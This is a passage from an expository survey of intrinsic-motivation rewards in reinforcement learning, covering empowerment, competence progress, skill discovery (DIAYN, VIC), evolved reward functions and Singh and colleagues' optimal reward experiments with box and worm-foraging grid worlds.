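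In the theory, how recently the last saving occurred matters far more than how large it was. IAC and several later methods rank activities by the size of recent progress, so they may be using the less informative signal. But the proof applies to searches far longer than any real computer could run, and the experiments used very small programs. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suspect that subjects such as biology and the weather are different, because each discovery tends to lead to new puzzles. In such a subject, a long record of steady progress might be a better guide than the date of the last breakthrough, but they don't yet have a mathematical description of a world with that property.

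## Competence and control as rewards, 2004 to 2025

Schmidhuber's and Oudeyer's curiosity rewards depend on how well an agent can predict. From 2004, researchers also designed rewards for ability, which are closer to White's effectance. Some reward an agent for getting better at a skill, and others for being in a position to control what happens next.

### Events that become skills

In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez (2004) built an agent that learned reusable skills before it had any task to use them for. Its simulated playroom contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks, one that turned music on and one that turned it off. The agent could move an eye, a hand and a marker. When the eye and hand were both on an object, the agent could use it, for example by flicking the switch or kicking the ball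 towards the marker.

The designers decided in advance that changes in light and sound were interesting, or "salient". The first time a salient event happened, the agent set up a skill for making it happen again. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a skill an option. It consists of a policy, a set of states in which the agent can start it, and a rule for when it ends. The agent can choose an option as if it were a single action, and one option can use another.

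Each skill has a model that predicts what will happen if the agent uses it, and the intrinsic reward for an event is the error in that prediction. In a companion paper, Singh and colleagues give the formula:

$$r = \tau\,[\,1 - P(s' \mid s)\,]$$

Here *s′* is the state in which the event occurs, *s* is the state just before it, and τ is a constant. *P* is roughly the probability that the skill's model assigned to the event. At first *P* is 0, so the reward is τ. If each repetition closes a tenth of the gap between *P* and 1, the reward falls to 35% of its first value after 10 repetitions and to about 0.5% after 50. By then the agent is trying to cause other events.

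This is still a reward for surprise, as in Schmidhuber's first system, but here the agent keeps a skill after the surprise wears off. The intrinsic reward affects only which events the agent practises. The agent learns the skill itself from a separate, fixed reward for bringing the event about, so it doesn't unlearn the skill once the event is no longer surprising.

The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was on. This took 14 actions, because the agent had to turn on the light to see which block started the music and then turn it off again. Controlling the light was the first skill the agent learned, and making the monkey cry out was the last. The agent kept using the switch long after the light had stopped giving much reward, because it needed the light to get to the music and the monkey. Barto and colleagues also ran a test 100 times in which the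 monkey's cry earned an extrinsic reward. An agent that also had the intrinsic reward learned to earn the extrinsic reward much more easily than one with the extrinsic reward alone.

Stout, Konidaris and Barto (2005) tried nearly the same algorithm in a grid world with two rooms. The simulated robot had to turn on a light to find the panel that opened a door, behind which a charger gave extrinsic reward. The robot could reliably work the light after about 2,500 steps and discovered how to open the door and charge itself after about 12,500. By the end of the experiment, at 25,000 steps, it still did everything that helped it reach the charger but had learned that turning the light off and closing the door weren't worth the effort.

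Stout and colleagues acknowledge that this reward also suffers from the noise problem. The designers can leave unpredictable events off the list of salient events, but only if they already know which events are unpredictable.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, a measure of control that requires no list of events. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain the measure by arguing that people try to make money, lead gangs and stay healthy, and that these aims all seem to involve control over one's surroundings.

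The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing an action and receives it later through its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information that the agent could send through it:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

*A* is the action, *S′* is what the agent observes afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state *s*. In the earlier example with two buttons and a lamp, the mutual information was 0.53 bits when the agent pressed both buttons equally often. No other way of choosing between them gives more, so the agent's empowerment is also 0.53 bits.

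Now suppose an agent stands in an open cell of a grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and every move works. If it chooses the four moves equally often, the entropy of its next position is

$$-4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

The action fully determines the next position, so the mutual information is the full 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible outcomes and the empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On ice that sends the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it does, the empowerment is 0, although the agent can still reach four different cells.

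When actions have deterministic outcomes, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent could bring about. The agent earns the reward for being where it could reach them, without having to try them all, so an agent that maximises empowerment looks for places with many options and tries to stay there.

Unlike curiosity, empowerment therefore doesn't fade as the agent learns. The open cell gives 2 bits on every visit. Salge and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent still has a reason to act when it has nothing left to learn. The disadvantage is that the agent may have no reason to move on, and can settle on a single object that it controls well.

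An agent calculates its empowerment from a model of what its actions do. In a place it has barely explored, the model's predictions are vague, so the agent calculates low empowerment there, as it would on ice, where its actions have unpredictable results. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent may then avoid a place it could have learned to control. They add that there is little theory about how learning affects empowerment.

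### Actions that matter only in combination

The effect of an action may depend on what the agent does next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example. An agent chooses 0 or 1 and looks at a display, then does both again. After the second choice, the display shows 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched, an operation called XOR.

| First choice | Second choice | Display after first choice | Display after second choice |
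|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The display shows 0 after the first choice whatever the agent does, so the agent's one-step empowerment at the start is zero. If the agent made that choice at random and has forgotten it, the second choice gives it no control either, because the display then shows 1 half the time whether the agent chooses 0 or 1.

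Over two steps, however, the agent can produce either a 0 or a 1 on the final display, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit. Its one-step empowerment values would add up to zero, which would wrongly suggest that it has no influence.

To avoid this error, an agent can calculate *n*-step empowerment, which treats each sequence of *n* actions as a single choice. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with *n*. With four moves and ten steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences. On an open grid, these end in only 121 different cells, which gives an empowerment of about 6.9 bits.

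Salge and colleagues save time by trying a random sample of action sequences and counting the different end states. This works when actions are deterministic, but it tends to miss end states that few sequences reach. If one sequence in a hundred reaches a state, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of finding it.

### Estimating control with an inverse model

Most agents that learn from images can't list all the possible outcomes of their actions. Belikov derives a substitute, which uses a network that looks at two successive states and guesses which action led from one to the other. This network is called an inverse model. The derivation goes as follows:

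1. Write the mutual information as the uncertainty about the action before seeing the outcome, minus the uncertainty afterwards: $I(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$.
2. The agent knows its own policy π, so it can compute the first term as the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$.
3. The second term is the average of $-\log p(a \mid s, s')$, where *p* is the true probability of each action given both states. The agent doesn't know *p*, so it trains an inverse model *q* to approximate it.
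4. On average, *q* can't give the actual actions a higher log-probability than *p* does. The difference is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.
5. Putting *q* in place of *p* can therefore only lower the total, which gives a lower bound:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the reward for a single step. In the open cell, an agent that chooses evenly gives each move a probability of ¼. If the inverse model assigns a probability of 1 to the move the agent made, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼, or 2 bits. An untrained model that gives each move ¼ produces a reward of 0. On the ice, even a perfect inverse model gives each move ¼, so the reward stays at 0.

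The reward can underestimate empowerment if the inverse model is poor or if the agent chooses its actions in a way that doesn't use the channel's full capacity. But the inverse model is usually much easier to learn than a model that predicts what happens next. Only one move leads from a cell to a given neighbour, whereas an agent in the open cell has four possible next positions, and a camera has far more possible next images.

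The estimate also creates new, easy ways to earn reward. A robot whose motors accept any force can keep raising its reward by using a wider range of forces, because this makes its actions harder to guess in advance but no harder to identify afterwards. Designers have to limit the range and add some noise, since without noise the mutual information can be infinite. Belikov also describes a robot with a notebook that might learn to write down random symbols, because anyone reading the notebook could tell exactly what the robot had done.

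### Competence progress on self-chosen goals

Empowerment measures how many things an agent could do, whether or not it does them. Alternatively, an agent can set its own goals and track whether it is getting better at reaching them. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) describes SAGG-RIAC, a successor to IAC that chooses among goals based on the agent's progress in competence.

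SAGG-RIAC works on two time scales. On the longer one, the robot generates goals and chooses among them according to how its ability to reach earlier goals has been changing. On the shorter one, it chooses actions to reach the current goal, guided by how well its models of its own movements are improving.

CURIOUS, which Cédric Colas and colleagues published in 2019, applies the same idea to a robot arm that moves cubes. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, set out its rule. The designers divide the possible goals into *N* modules, such as the position of one cube. The agent's competence in a module is the share of recent test attempts that succeeded, and its learning progress *LP* is the rate at which this share changes. It chooses module *i* with probability

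$$p_i = \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where ε is the share of choices that it makes at random. Here is an invented example with four modules and ε at 0.2:

| Module | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Progress | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hand | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 5% |
| Push a cube | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 58% |
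| Lift a cube | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 32% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The agent mostly ignores skills it has mastered and skills it can't do. It also returns to lifting when it starts to forget how, because the rule uses the absolute value of progress. Its interest in a skill can therefore come back. The playroom agent's interest in the light returned only when the light came on in an unfamiliar state.

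Measuring competence doesn't remove the difficulty of telling learning from luck, because a success rate based on a few attempts also varies by chance.

The agent must also be able to check whether it has succeeded. RIG ("reinforcement learning with imagined goals", 2018) compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and draws its goals from the space of such lists. Its reward is minus the distance between the current list and the goal. RIG can draw infinitely many goals, and practice at one helps with others nearby, but its selection method doesn't account for whether a goal is too easy or too hard.

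### Skills without goals

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, dropped explicit goals altogether. In their method, DIAYN, the agent draws a number *z* at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Its policy takes *z* as an input, so each number can come to stand for a different skill. A second network, the discriminator, sees the state and guesses *z*. The agent's reward is

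$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where *q* is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right number and *p* is the probability with which the agent drew it. With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 3 bits when the discriminator is certain and right, and 0 when it has no idea. The reward has the same form as the one from the inverse model, with a whole skill in place of a single action.

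The full objective has two further terms:

$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

The first term rewards skills that lead to different states. The second rewards acting as randomly as possible. The third penalises skills that an observer could recognise from the actions alone, since actions can be distinctive without affecting the environment.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that simulated robots learned to walk and jump without any reward for either. In several standard tests, one of the learned skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward, so someone with access to that reward had to identify the successful skill. The skills were also a good starting point for learning a task afterwards.

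Telling skills apart is a weak requirement. Belikov imagines an agent that starts at the centre of a disc, can see its own position, and assigns each skill a slice of the disc. One short step into the right slice identifies the skill, and if the sensors are precise, walking to the edge earns no more reward. Adding skills only makes the slices thinner. Similarly, a robot arm could earn full reward by waving in patterns that are easy to classify.

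The term for random action should help a little, because an agent that moves randomly near the centre will often stray into the wrong slice. Belikov suggests adding a reward for novelty, such as distance from the other states the agent has visited, which would push the skills outwards.

Lintunen (2025) argues in *VendiRL* that skills can be diverse in many senses, and that being easy to tell apart is only one of them. He measures diversity with a score from ecology that compares every pair of skills to estimate the effective number of distinct ones. For eight skills, the score runs from 1 if they are all identical to 8 if they have nothing in common. Eight random skills scored 2.6, and eight learned by maximising mutual information scored 7.6.

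That comparison measured how much the skills overlapped, so eight thin slices of a disc could score well too. With a different measure of similarity, the same score rewards skills that go in different directions or spread over areas of different sizes. A designer who cares which differences matter has to choose the measure, which requires some of the prior knowledge that DIAYN was meant to avoid.

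### Four kinds of competence

By 2025 researchers had proposed several formal rewards for competence, while self-determination theory still treated competence as one psychological need. In 2024, Deterding and colleagues went through the theory's main texts and found four meanings of "competence". Lintunen and colleagues then looked for a formal reward to match each meaning.

| Facet | What the person notices | Closest formal rewards | Where the match is weak |
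|---|---|---|---|
| Effectance | My action caused something, perhaps unintentionally | RIDE | The reward fades with repetition, but recent versions of the theory don't require novelty |
| Skill use | I have a chance to use a skill, or am using one | Learning progress, VIC, DIAYN | DIAYN picks its skills at random, which people rarely do |
| Task performance | I am doing well at something, or at something that takes skill | RIG, CURIOUS | RIG ignores difficulty |
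| Capacity growth | My skills are getting stronger, or I have more of them | Learning progress, VIC, the playroom agent | The playroom agent adds skills automatically and gets no reward for having more |

RIDE, a 2020 method, rewards an agent for the size of the change it causes, divided by the square root of the number of times it has visited the resulting state. The reward for the same change is therefore half as large on the fourth visit as on the first. RIDE measures change using only features that the agent's actions can affect, so a passing car doesn't add to the reward. The fading reward fits White's original idea of effectance, which involved novelty.

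Variational intrinsic control (VIC) dates from 2016 and resembles DIAYN. It learns which skills to use in a given situation, favouring those that lead to recognisably different end states. In theory it also encourages the agent to keep a wide range of skills, but Eysenbach and colleagues found that the range can shrink to a few.

DIAYN is probably the least convincing match with human motivation, because it rewards skills that a discriminator can tell apart, and this isn't obviously what people enjoy about using a skill. For example, a pianist can enjoy playing without caring whether anyone could distinguish it from playing the organ.

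Learning progress fits three of the four facets of competence, and Lintunen and colleagues take this as some support for treating competence as one need. But they can't see how effectance, doing well at a chosen task and acquiring new skills reduce to the same formula. They compare definitions and haven't tested any of these rewards against human behaviour. The comparison does show what the verbal theory leaves out. For example, people can only be motivated by their effects on the world if they can tell those effects from changes that would have happened anyway.

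### Curiosity and empowerment compared

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested the two kinds of motivation in the same grid world, which contained walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which the agent slid unpredictably. The agent started in a corner with a narrow exit between walls and lava. It could reach a larger area beyond by a short route over ice or a longer one over firm ground. It could only step forward, turn left or turn right.

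The first agent was tabular, meaning that it kept a table of its possible positions and directions and counted what happened after each action. It ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds, with one of these rewards:

- Novelty is minus the logarithm of a state's share of all visits so far.
- Information gain is the amount by which the agent expects the next observation to change its model.
- Empowerment covers one step ahead.
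- Two mixed rewards add or multiply information gain and empowerment.

The agent with information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it behaved and slid into the lava. The agent with empowerment never died and never left its starting state, probably because it had so few actions. From any spot on firm ground, a step and each of the two turns lead to three different outcomes (bumping into a wall counts as one), so one-step empowerment is about 1.58 bits almost everywhere and the agent had nothing to gain by leaving.

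Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. The agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice after identifying it as uncontrollable.

The second agent was DreamerV3, which learns a compressed description of the world from images. It ran for a million steps. With empowerment as its reward, it explored its whole starting room but didn't get through the exit. The mixed rewards helped it less than they helped the tabular agent.

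Mantiuk and colleagues then used only intrinsic rewards to train Dreamer on four simpler kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. Afterwards, they tested it in new grids with only extrinsic reward. Novelty and information gain prepared it better for predictable grids, and empowerment prepared it better for random ones. The mixed rewards generally did at least as well as either of their components.

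Two of the failures involve Dreamer's own learning. Its representation of the world kept shifting slightly, so familiar places counted as new and the novelty-seeking agent could earn reward by going back and forth between a few of them. The agent rewarded for information gain fixated on walls that moved at random.

Dreamer's version of information gain measures what an observation reveals about the current state of the world, so it can keep rewarding an agent for observing noise after the agent has learned the odds. In Belikov's example of a fair die, each throw provides about 2.6 bits of information about which face came up, however well the agent knows that the die is fair. Information gain about the odds themselves should, in theory, protect the agent from noise, because the agent stops learning once it knows them.

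These are small grid worlds, and the tabular results come from five rounds. Empowerment's poor results may also reflect its one-step horizon more than the idea itself, since an agent that looked further ahead would have had a reason to prefer the larger area. Combining the rewards helped because information gain drew the agent out of its corner while empowerment kept it off the ice.

### Goals that a reward function may miss

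All these systems turn goals into reward functions. They rely on what Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Lintunen and colleagues say that most competence-based rewards depend on this hypothesis, which they treat as an assumption.

One defence is that a goal can be any set of constraints on behaviour, such as keeping a cube moving, and not only a place to reach. Lintunen says that any behaviour an agent could produce by maximising some reward can serve as a goal. This is true, but it covers only the goals that some reward can express, and a critic doubts that every goal can be expressed that way.

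A variation on the XOR world shows that the doubt is justified. Suppose the display always shows 0 and the agent's goal is to make its second choice differ from its first. The reward function depends only on the display and the current choice. To favour choosing 0 then 1 over choosing 0 twice, it must give more reward for 1 than for 0 at the second step. To favour choosing 1 then 0 over choosing 1 twice, it must give more reward for 0 than for 1 at that step. It can't do both, so no such reward function captures the goal.

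The problem disappears if the reward function also takes the first choice as input. Many objections of this kind concern how much of the past the reward function has access to, and a designer can often answer them by giving it a memory.

Memory doesn't help with limits on risk. A designer might want the agent in the lava world to explore as much as it can while keeping its chance of dying below 1%. With a penalty for dying, the agent will accept more deaths wherever there is more to discover. A penalty that gives a 1% risk in one grid will give a different risk in another, so no single penalty expresses the limit.

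Agents that set their own goals can usually choose only goals that their designers gave them a way to represent. The playroom agent was limited to a list of salient events, CURIOUS is limited to hand-made modules, and RIG is limited to goals that are a particular kind of image. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system, relaxes this restriction by generating new environments as program code, each with its own reward function. But it relies on models of human judgement to decide which environments are interesting.

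## The reward function as a product of evolution, 1991 to 2010

Designers wrote the reward functions of all the agents described so far. Animals have no designer, and they can't learn all their goals either, as Batali and Grundy (1996) explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. To learn, an animal needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. If it had to learn that too, it would need another standard to learn it by, so at least one standard must be innate.

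Ackley and Littman let a population of simulated agents evolve reward functions in work from 1991, published as *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). The agents only had to survive and reproduce, and nobody ranked or scored them.

### Inherited goals

The agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators and hiding places. Each had two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in the agent's surroundings and bodily state, and produced one number for how good the situation was. The action network took in the same information and chose one of four moves. Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, describes how the parts worked together:

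1. An agent inherits a string of 336 bits. These fix the weights of its evaluation network for life and set the starting weights of its action network.
2. After each move, the agent subtracts its evaluation of the previous situation from its evaluation of the new one. The difference is its reward.
3. The agent adjusts its action network to make rewarded moves more likely and punished moves less likely.
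4. The agent dies if it runs out of energy or a predator kills it. If it stores enough energy, it reproduces. Its offspring get a copy of its bits with occasional mutations, or a mixture of bits from two nearby parents, but nothing that a parent learned.

Suppose an agent's evaluation network gives 0.2 to an empty view and 0.7 to a plant in the next cell. A step that brings the agent next to a plant earns the difference, 0.5, as its reward, so the agent learns to approach plants. An agent that inherits the opposite preference learns to avoid plants just as efficiently and starves. Survival and reproduction therefore select among inherited goals.

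Ackley and Littman compared this population with four others. They ran each kind of population 100 times, until all the agents had died or a million time steps had passed. They reported no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the world with their own settings in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They ran each kind 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps.

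| Population | What its agents do | Result in the original | Mean lifetime in the rebuild | Runs alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | Inherit both networks and learn | Lasted longest, by a small margin | 1,075 steps | 479 |
| Learning only | Start with random networks and learn, but pass nothing on | Lasted almost as long | 1,015 steps | 347 |
| Random movement | Ignore their senses | Did worse than the learners | 864 steps | 132 |
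| Fixed random weights | Neither learn nor evolve | Did considerably worse than random movement | 905 steps | 133 |
| Evolution only | Inherit an action network that never changes | Did little better than fixed random weights | 837 steps | 92 |

In the original, about 60% of the evolution-only populations had died out by step 1,500. The rebuild reverses some of the lowest rankings but confirms that learning mattered most and that adding evolution helped further. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo found the same pattern when they replaced the networks with short lists of rules. With the rules, evolution added 128 steps to what learning achieved alone, compared with 61 with the networks.

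Learning without evolution succeeded even though those agents had random goals. Ackley and Littman suggested that chance produces good goals more easily than good behaviour. If a few of the founders happened to value the right things, learning could supply the behaviour. Their world made good goals easier to produce by chance. Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as direct inputs, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. A random network could be useful by giving both inputs a positive weight.

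### From inherited goals to inherited behaviour

Ackley and Littman let one long-lived population continue well past the million-step limit to see which genes mattered. Mutation changes all genes at the same rate. If a gene is important for survival, agents with a damaged copy tend to die out, so the gene changes slowly across the population. Ackley and Littman compared genes for evaluating food, genes for acting on food, and genes with no function, which they had inserted as a baseline.

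The genes with no function changed fastest, as expected. The evaluation genes changed most slowly for the first 600,000 steps, and the action genes did after that. At first the agents had to learn to approach food, which required inheriting the goal of being near it. Later they were born approaching food, so a mutation in the goal did less damage.

Ackley and Littman interpreted this shift as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes innate. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin described the effect in 1896. It doesn't require offspring to inherit what their parents learned. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* distinguishes two parts of the process. Learning lets agents survive with imperfect instincts, but it also has drawbacks, so agents born with the right behaviour gain an advantage over agents that must learn it.

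Selection can thus stop preserving an inherited goal once the behaviour it produced becomes innate, and mutations can then accumulate in the goal. The evidence for this comes from a single run, and the 2026 rebuild stopped far too early to test it.

The experiment is also limited in a more basic way as an account of intrinsic motivation, because being near food is an extrinsic goal. The evaluation network's input covered only the current situation, not what the agent had predicted or how well it was learning, so no mutation could have produced a reward for surprise or learning progress. The designers had also built in the rule that agents learn from changes in their evaluation, so selection determined what the agents valued but not whether they learned from those values.

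Batali and Grundy made the goals harder to find. One of their worlds had 16 states, each labelled with four binary digits, and each of the agent's four actions flipped one digit. A state with two 1s added a point to the agent's fitness, a state with three or four took a point away, and the others had no effect. The agents saw the digits but had no separate signal for health or energy.

In some of their worlds, populations evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve the agents' behaviour. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often helped by exploiting regularities in the world or making its important features easier to learn. An agent can apparently do better with somewhat inaccurate evaluations of what is good for it than with accurate ones.

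### The optimal reward problem

In 2009 and 2010, Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg turned this possibility into an optimisation problem. They asked which reward function a given agent should have if the aim is to make it as fit as possible. The problem, as Singh and colleagues define it, has four parts:

- The agent *A* includes its learning algorithm, its memory and its other settings.
- The space of reward functions $\mathcal{R}_A$ contains every reward function that the agent could have.
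- The distribution of environments $P(\mathcal{E})$ gives the probability that the agent will be born into each possible world.
- The fitness function *F* takes the complete history *h* of a lifetime and returns a number, such as how many children the agent had.

The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

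To evaluate a candidate reward function, a researcher gives it to an agent, draws an environment at random, and lets the agent learn there for a lifetime. The fitness function then scores that whole lifetime. The researcher repeats this many times, averages the scores, and compares the average with those of other candidates. The agent learns to maximise only its reward and has no access to the fitness function.

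One search runs inside the other. In the inner search, an agent learns during its lifetime what is true of its own environment, such as where the food is. The outer search finds a reward function that works across all the environments, so it can build in only what stays the same across them, such as the fact that food is good and facts about the agent itself.

The most obvious reward function rewards fitness directly, for example with 1 for the birth of a child and 0 for everything else. Singh and colleagues require the set $\mathcal{R}_A$ to include this fitness-based reward, so by definition the best reward function in the set can't do worse than it. The best one does better whenever an agent rewarded only for fitness would fail to learn the fittest behaviour in the time it has. Rewarding something that leads to fitness can then improve the agent's chances of learning that behaviour.

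### Boxes and play

The first experiment used a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the grid's four corners each held a box. The boxes stayed in place throughout an agent's life, but their corners varied between lives, giving six possible environments.

A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escaped. The agent therefore had to eat on the step after it opened the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Every meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and satisfied its hunger for one step.

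The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the expected return of each action in each state. It had six actions: four moves, opening and eating. An agent acting at random at a closed box had a 1 in 6 chance of opening it, but only a 1 in 36 chance of opening it and then eating. An untrained agent would therefore receive a reward for the half-open state six times as often as a reward for eating.

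Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of the agent's location. They tested the functions under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps but there was no food in the first half, so nothing the agent did during that time could increase its fitness.

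The table compares the best reward function in each condition with the best one that rewarded only eating:

| State | Constant: best | Constant: eating only | Step: best | Step: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
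| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function rewards a hungry agent for opening a box. In the step condition, it only penalises the agent less for doing so, which has the same effect. Adding a fixed amount to every reward value doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a penalty of 0.01 where the usual penalty is 0.05 works like a reward of 0.04.

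That difference produces play before any food exists. Over ten steps without food, an agent with the best reward function gets −0.50 if it wanders and −0.46 if it opens a box once, so it learns the way to the boxes and keeps opening them. An agent rewarded only for eating gets −0.10 in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer the boxes. When food appears at step 10,000, the agent that has been playing already knows the way to the boxes.

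The small penalties for hunger also help. The agent starts out expecting a return of about zero, so whatever it tries is worse than expected, and it tries something else. When Singh and colleagues set the reward for hunger to exactly zero, agents rewarded only for eating did much worse. A fair comparison therefore has to include the hunger penalty in the eating-only reward, and the best reward function still produced more meals over a lifetime.

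The reward function also taught the agents to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. This usually works better than waiting at one box, because an open box takes ten steps to close on average and the trip between boxes usually takes fewer. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Under some of the other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

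Singh and colleagues could find a reward for opening boxes only because they had let the reward depend on the state of the boxes. They also chose the values to test after some experience with these grids. The experiment shows that scoring agents by their meals can favour play, but it doesn't show how evolution would make reward depend on boxes in the first place.

### Searching for food out of sight

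In the second experiment, the reward could depend on the agent's own history. The agent, drawn as a bird, lived on a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see the worm only from the same cell. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird lived for 10,000 steps, and each worm it ate added 1 to its fitness.

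The bird counted what followed each of its actions, built a model of the world from the counts, and planned with the model at every step. The model's predictions were based only on what the bird could see at the moment, with no record of which corridors it had just checked, so the model predicted food wherever the bird had found food before.

Singh and colleagues considered rewards with two parts:

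$$r(s,a) = \beta_F\,\phi_F(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took action *a* in state *s*. The second part is 0 for an action that the bird took in that state one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. The search looked for the best weights, $\beta_F$ and $\beta_c$, and the results are averages over 200 lives:

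| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on doing something not done recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It typically ate one worm and then got stuck, because its model kept predicting food where there was none, while random movement eventually took the bird to every corridor. With the best reward, the bird's model was just as wrong, but the reward for neglected actions led it away from the places it had just visited, so it searched the corridors systematically.

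The fitness function counted only worms eaten, yet an action that the bird last took ten steps ago earns a reward of about 0.89, six times the reward for eating a worm. The reward for eating still matters, because without it the bird would eat a worm only when eating was an action it hadn't taken recently.

This motivation also lasts. The bird's interest in a corridor returns as time passes, which is useful because the food keeps moving, whereas an agent rewarded for learning progress loses interest for good once it has nothing more to learn there. The bird has to keep exploring all its life, while most applications of reinforcement learning treat exploration as a temporary phase.

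### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In both experiments, the best reward function made up for a weakness in the agent. The agent in the box world didn't live long enough to learn the best behaviour from meals alone, and the bird's model couldn't represent where the worm might be. Singh and colleagues conclude that compensating for such limits is a major function of intrinsic rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the idea further in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010).

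An agent without these limits wouldn't need the extra rewards. If its world stayed the same, and it had enough time and an algorithm certain to find the best policy, rewarding it for fitness would eventually produce the fittest behaviour. But fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, so two agents that end up behaving identically can differ a great deal in fitness if one learned faster.

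The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had made a related argument in 2006, which Singh and colleagues quote. They argued that an agent that fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world does strictly better by maximising only its expected number of descendants than by also valuing eating or sex. It would still eat, and might explore, but only when doing so served that aim. Agents without such understanding benefit from valuing intermediate steps, such as eating and sex, for their own sake.

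The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as its environment, which is why the formula attaches the subscript *A* to the reward function. An intrinsic reward that helps a weak learner may hold back a better one. If the bird could remember which corridors it had just checked, for example, it could plan its search, and a large reward for neglected actions would probably waste its time.

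Some researchers use extra rewards only as temporary hints, which speed up learning without changing the best policy. Singh and colleagues argue that such hints wouldn't have worked here. Their influence disappears as the agent learns, so a hint about boxes might have lost its effect during the 10,000 steps without food. The bird's problem was its faulty model, so it needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently.

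These results also complicate the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, never how. Designers who reward intermediate steps often get agents that repeat those steps and never finish the task. Singh and colleagues still think the advice is good for people who write reward functions by hand. The agents that kept opening boxes without eating show how easily rewards for intermediate steps can go wrong. An extensive search can find a balance that a designer would probably miss.

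### A difference of degree

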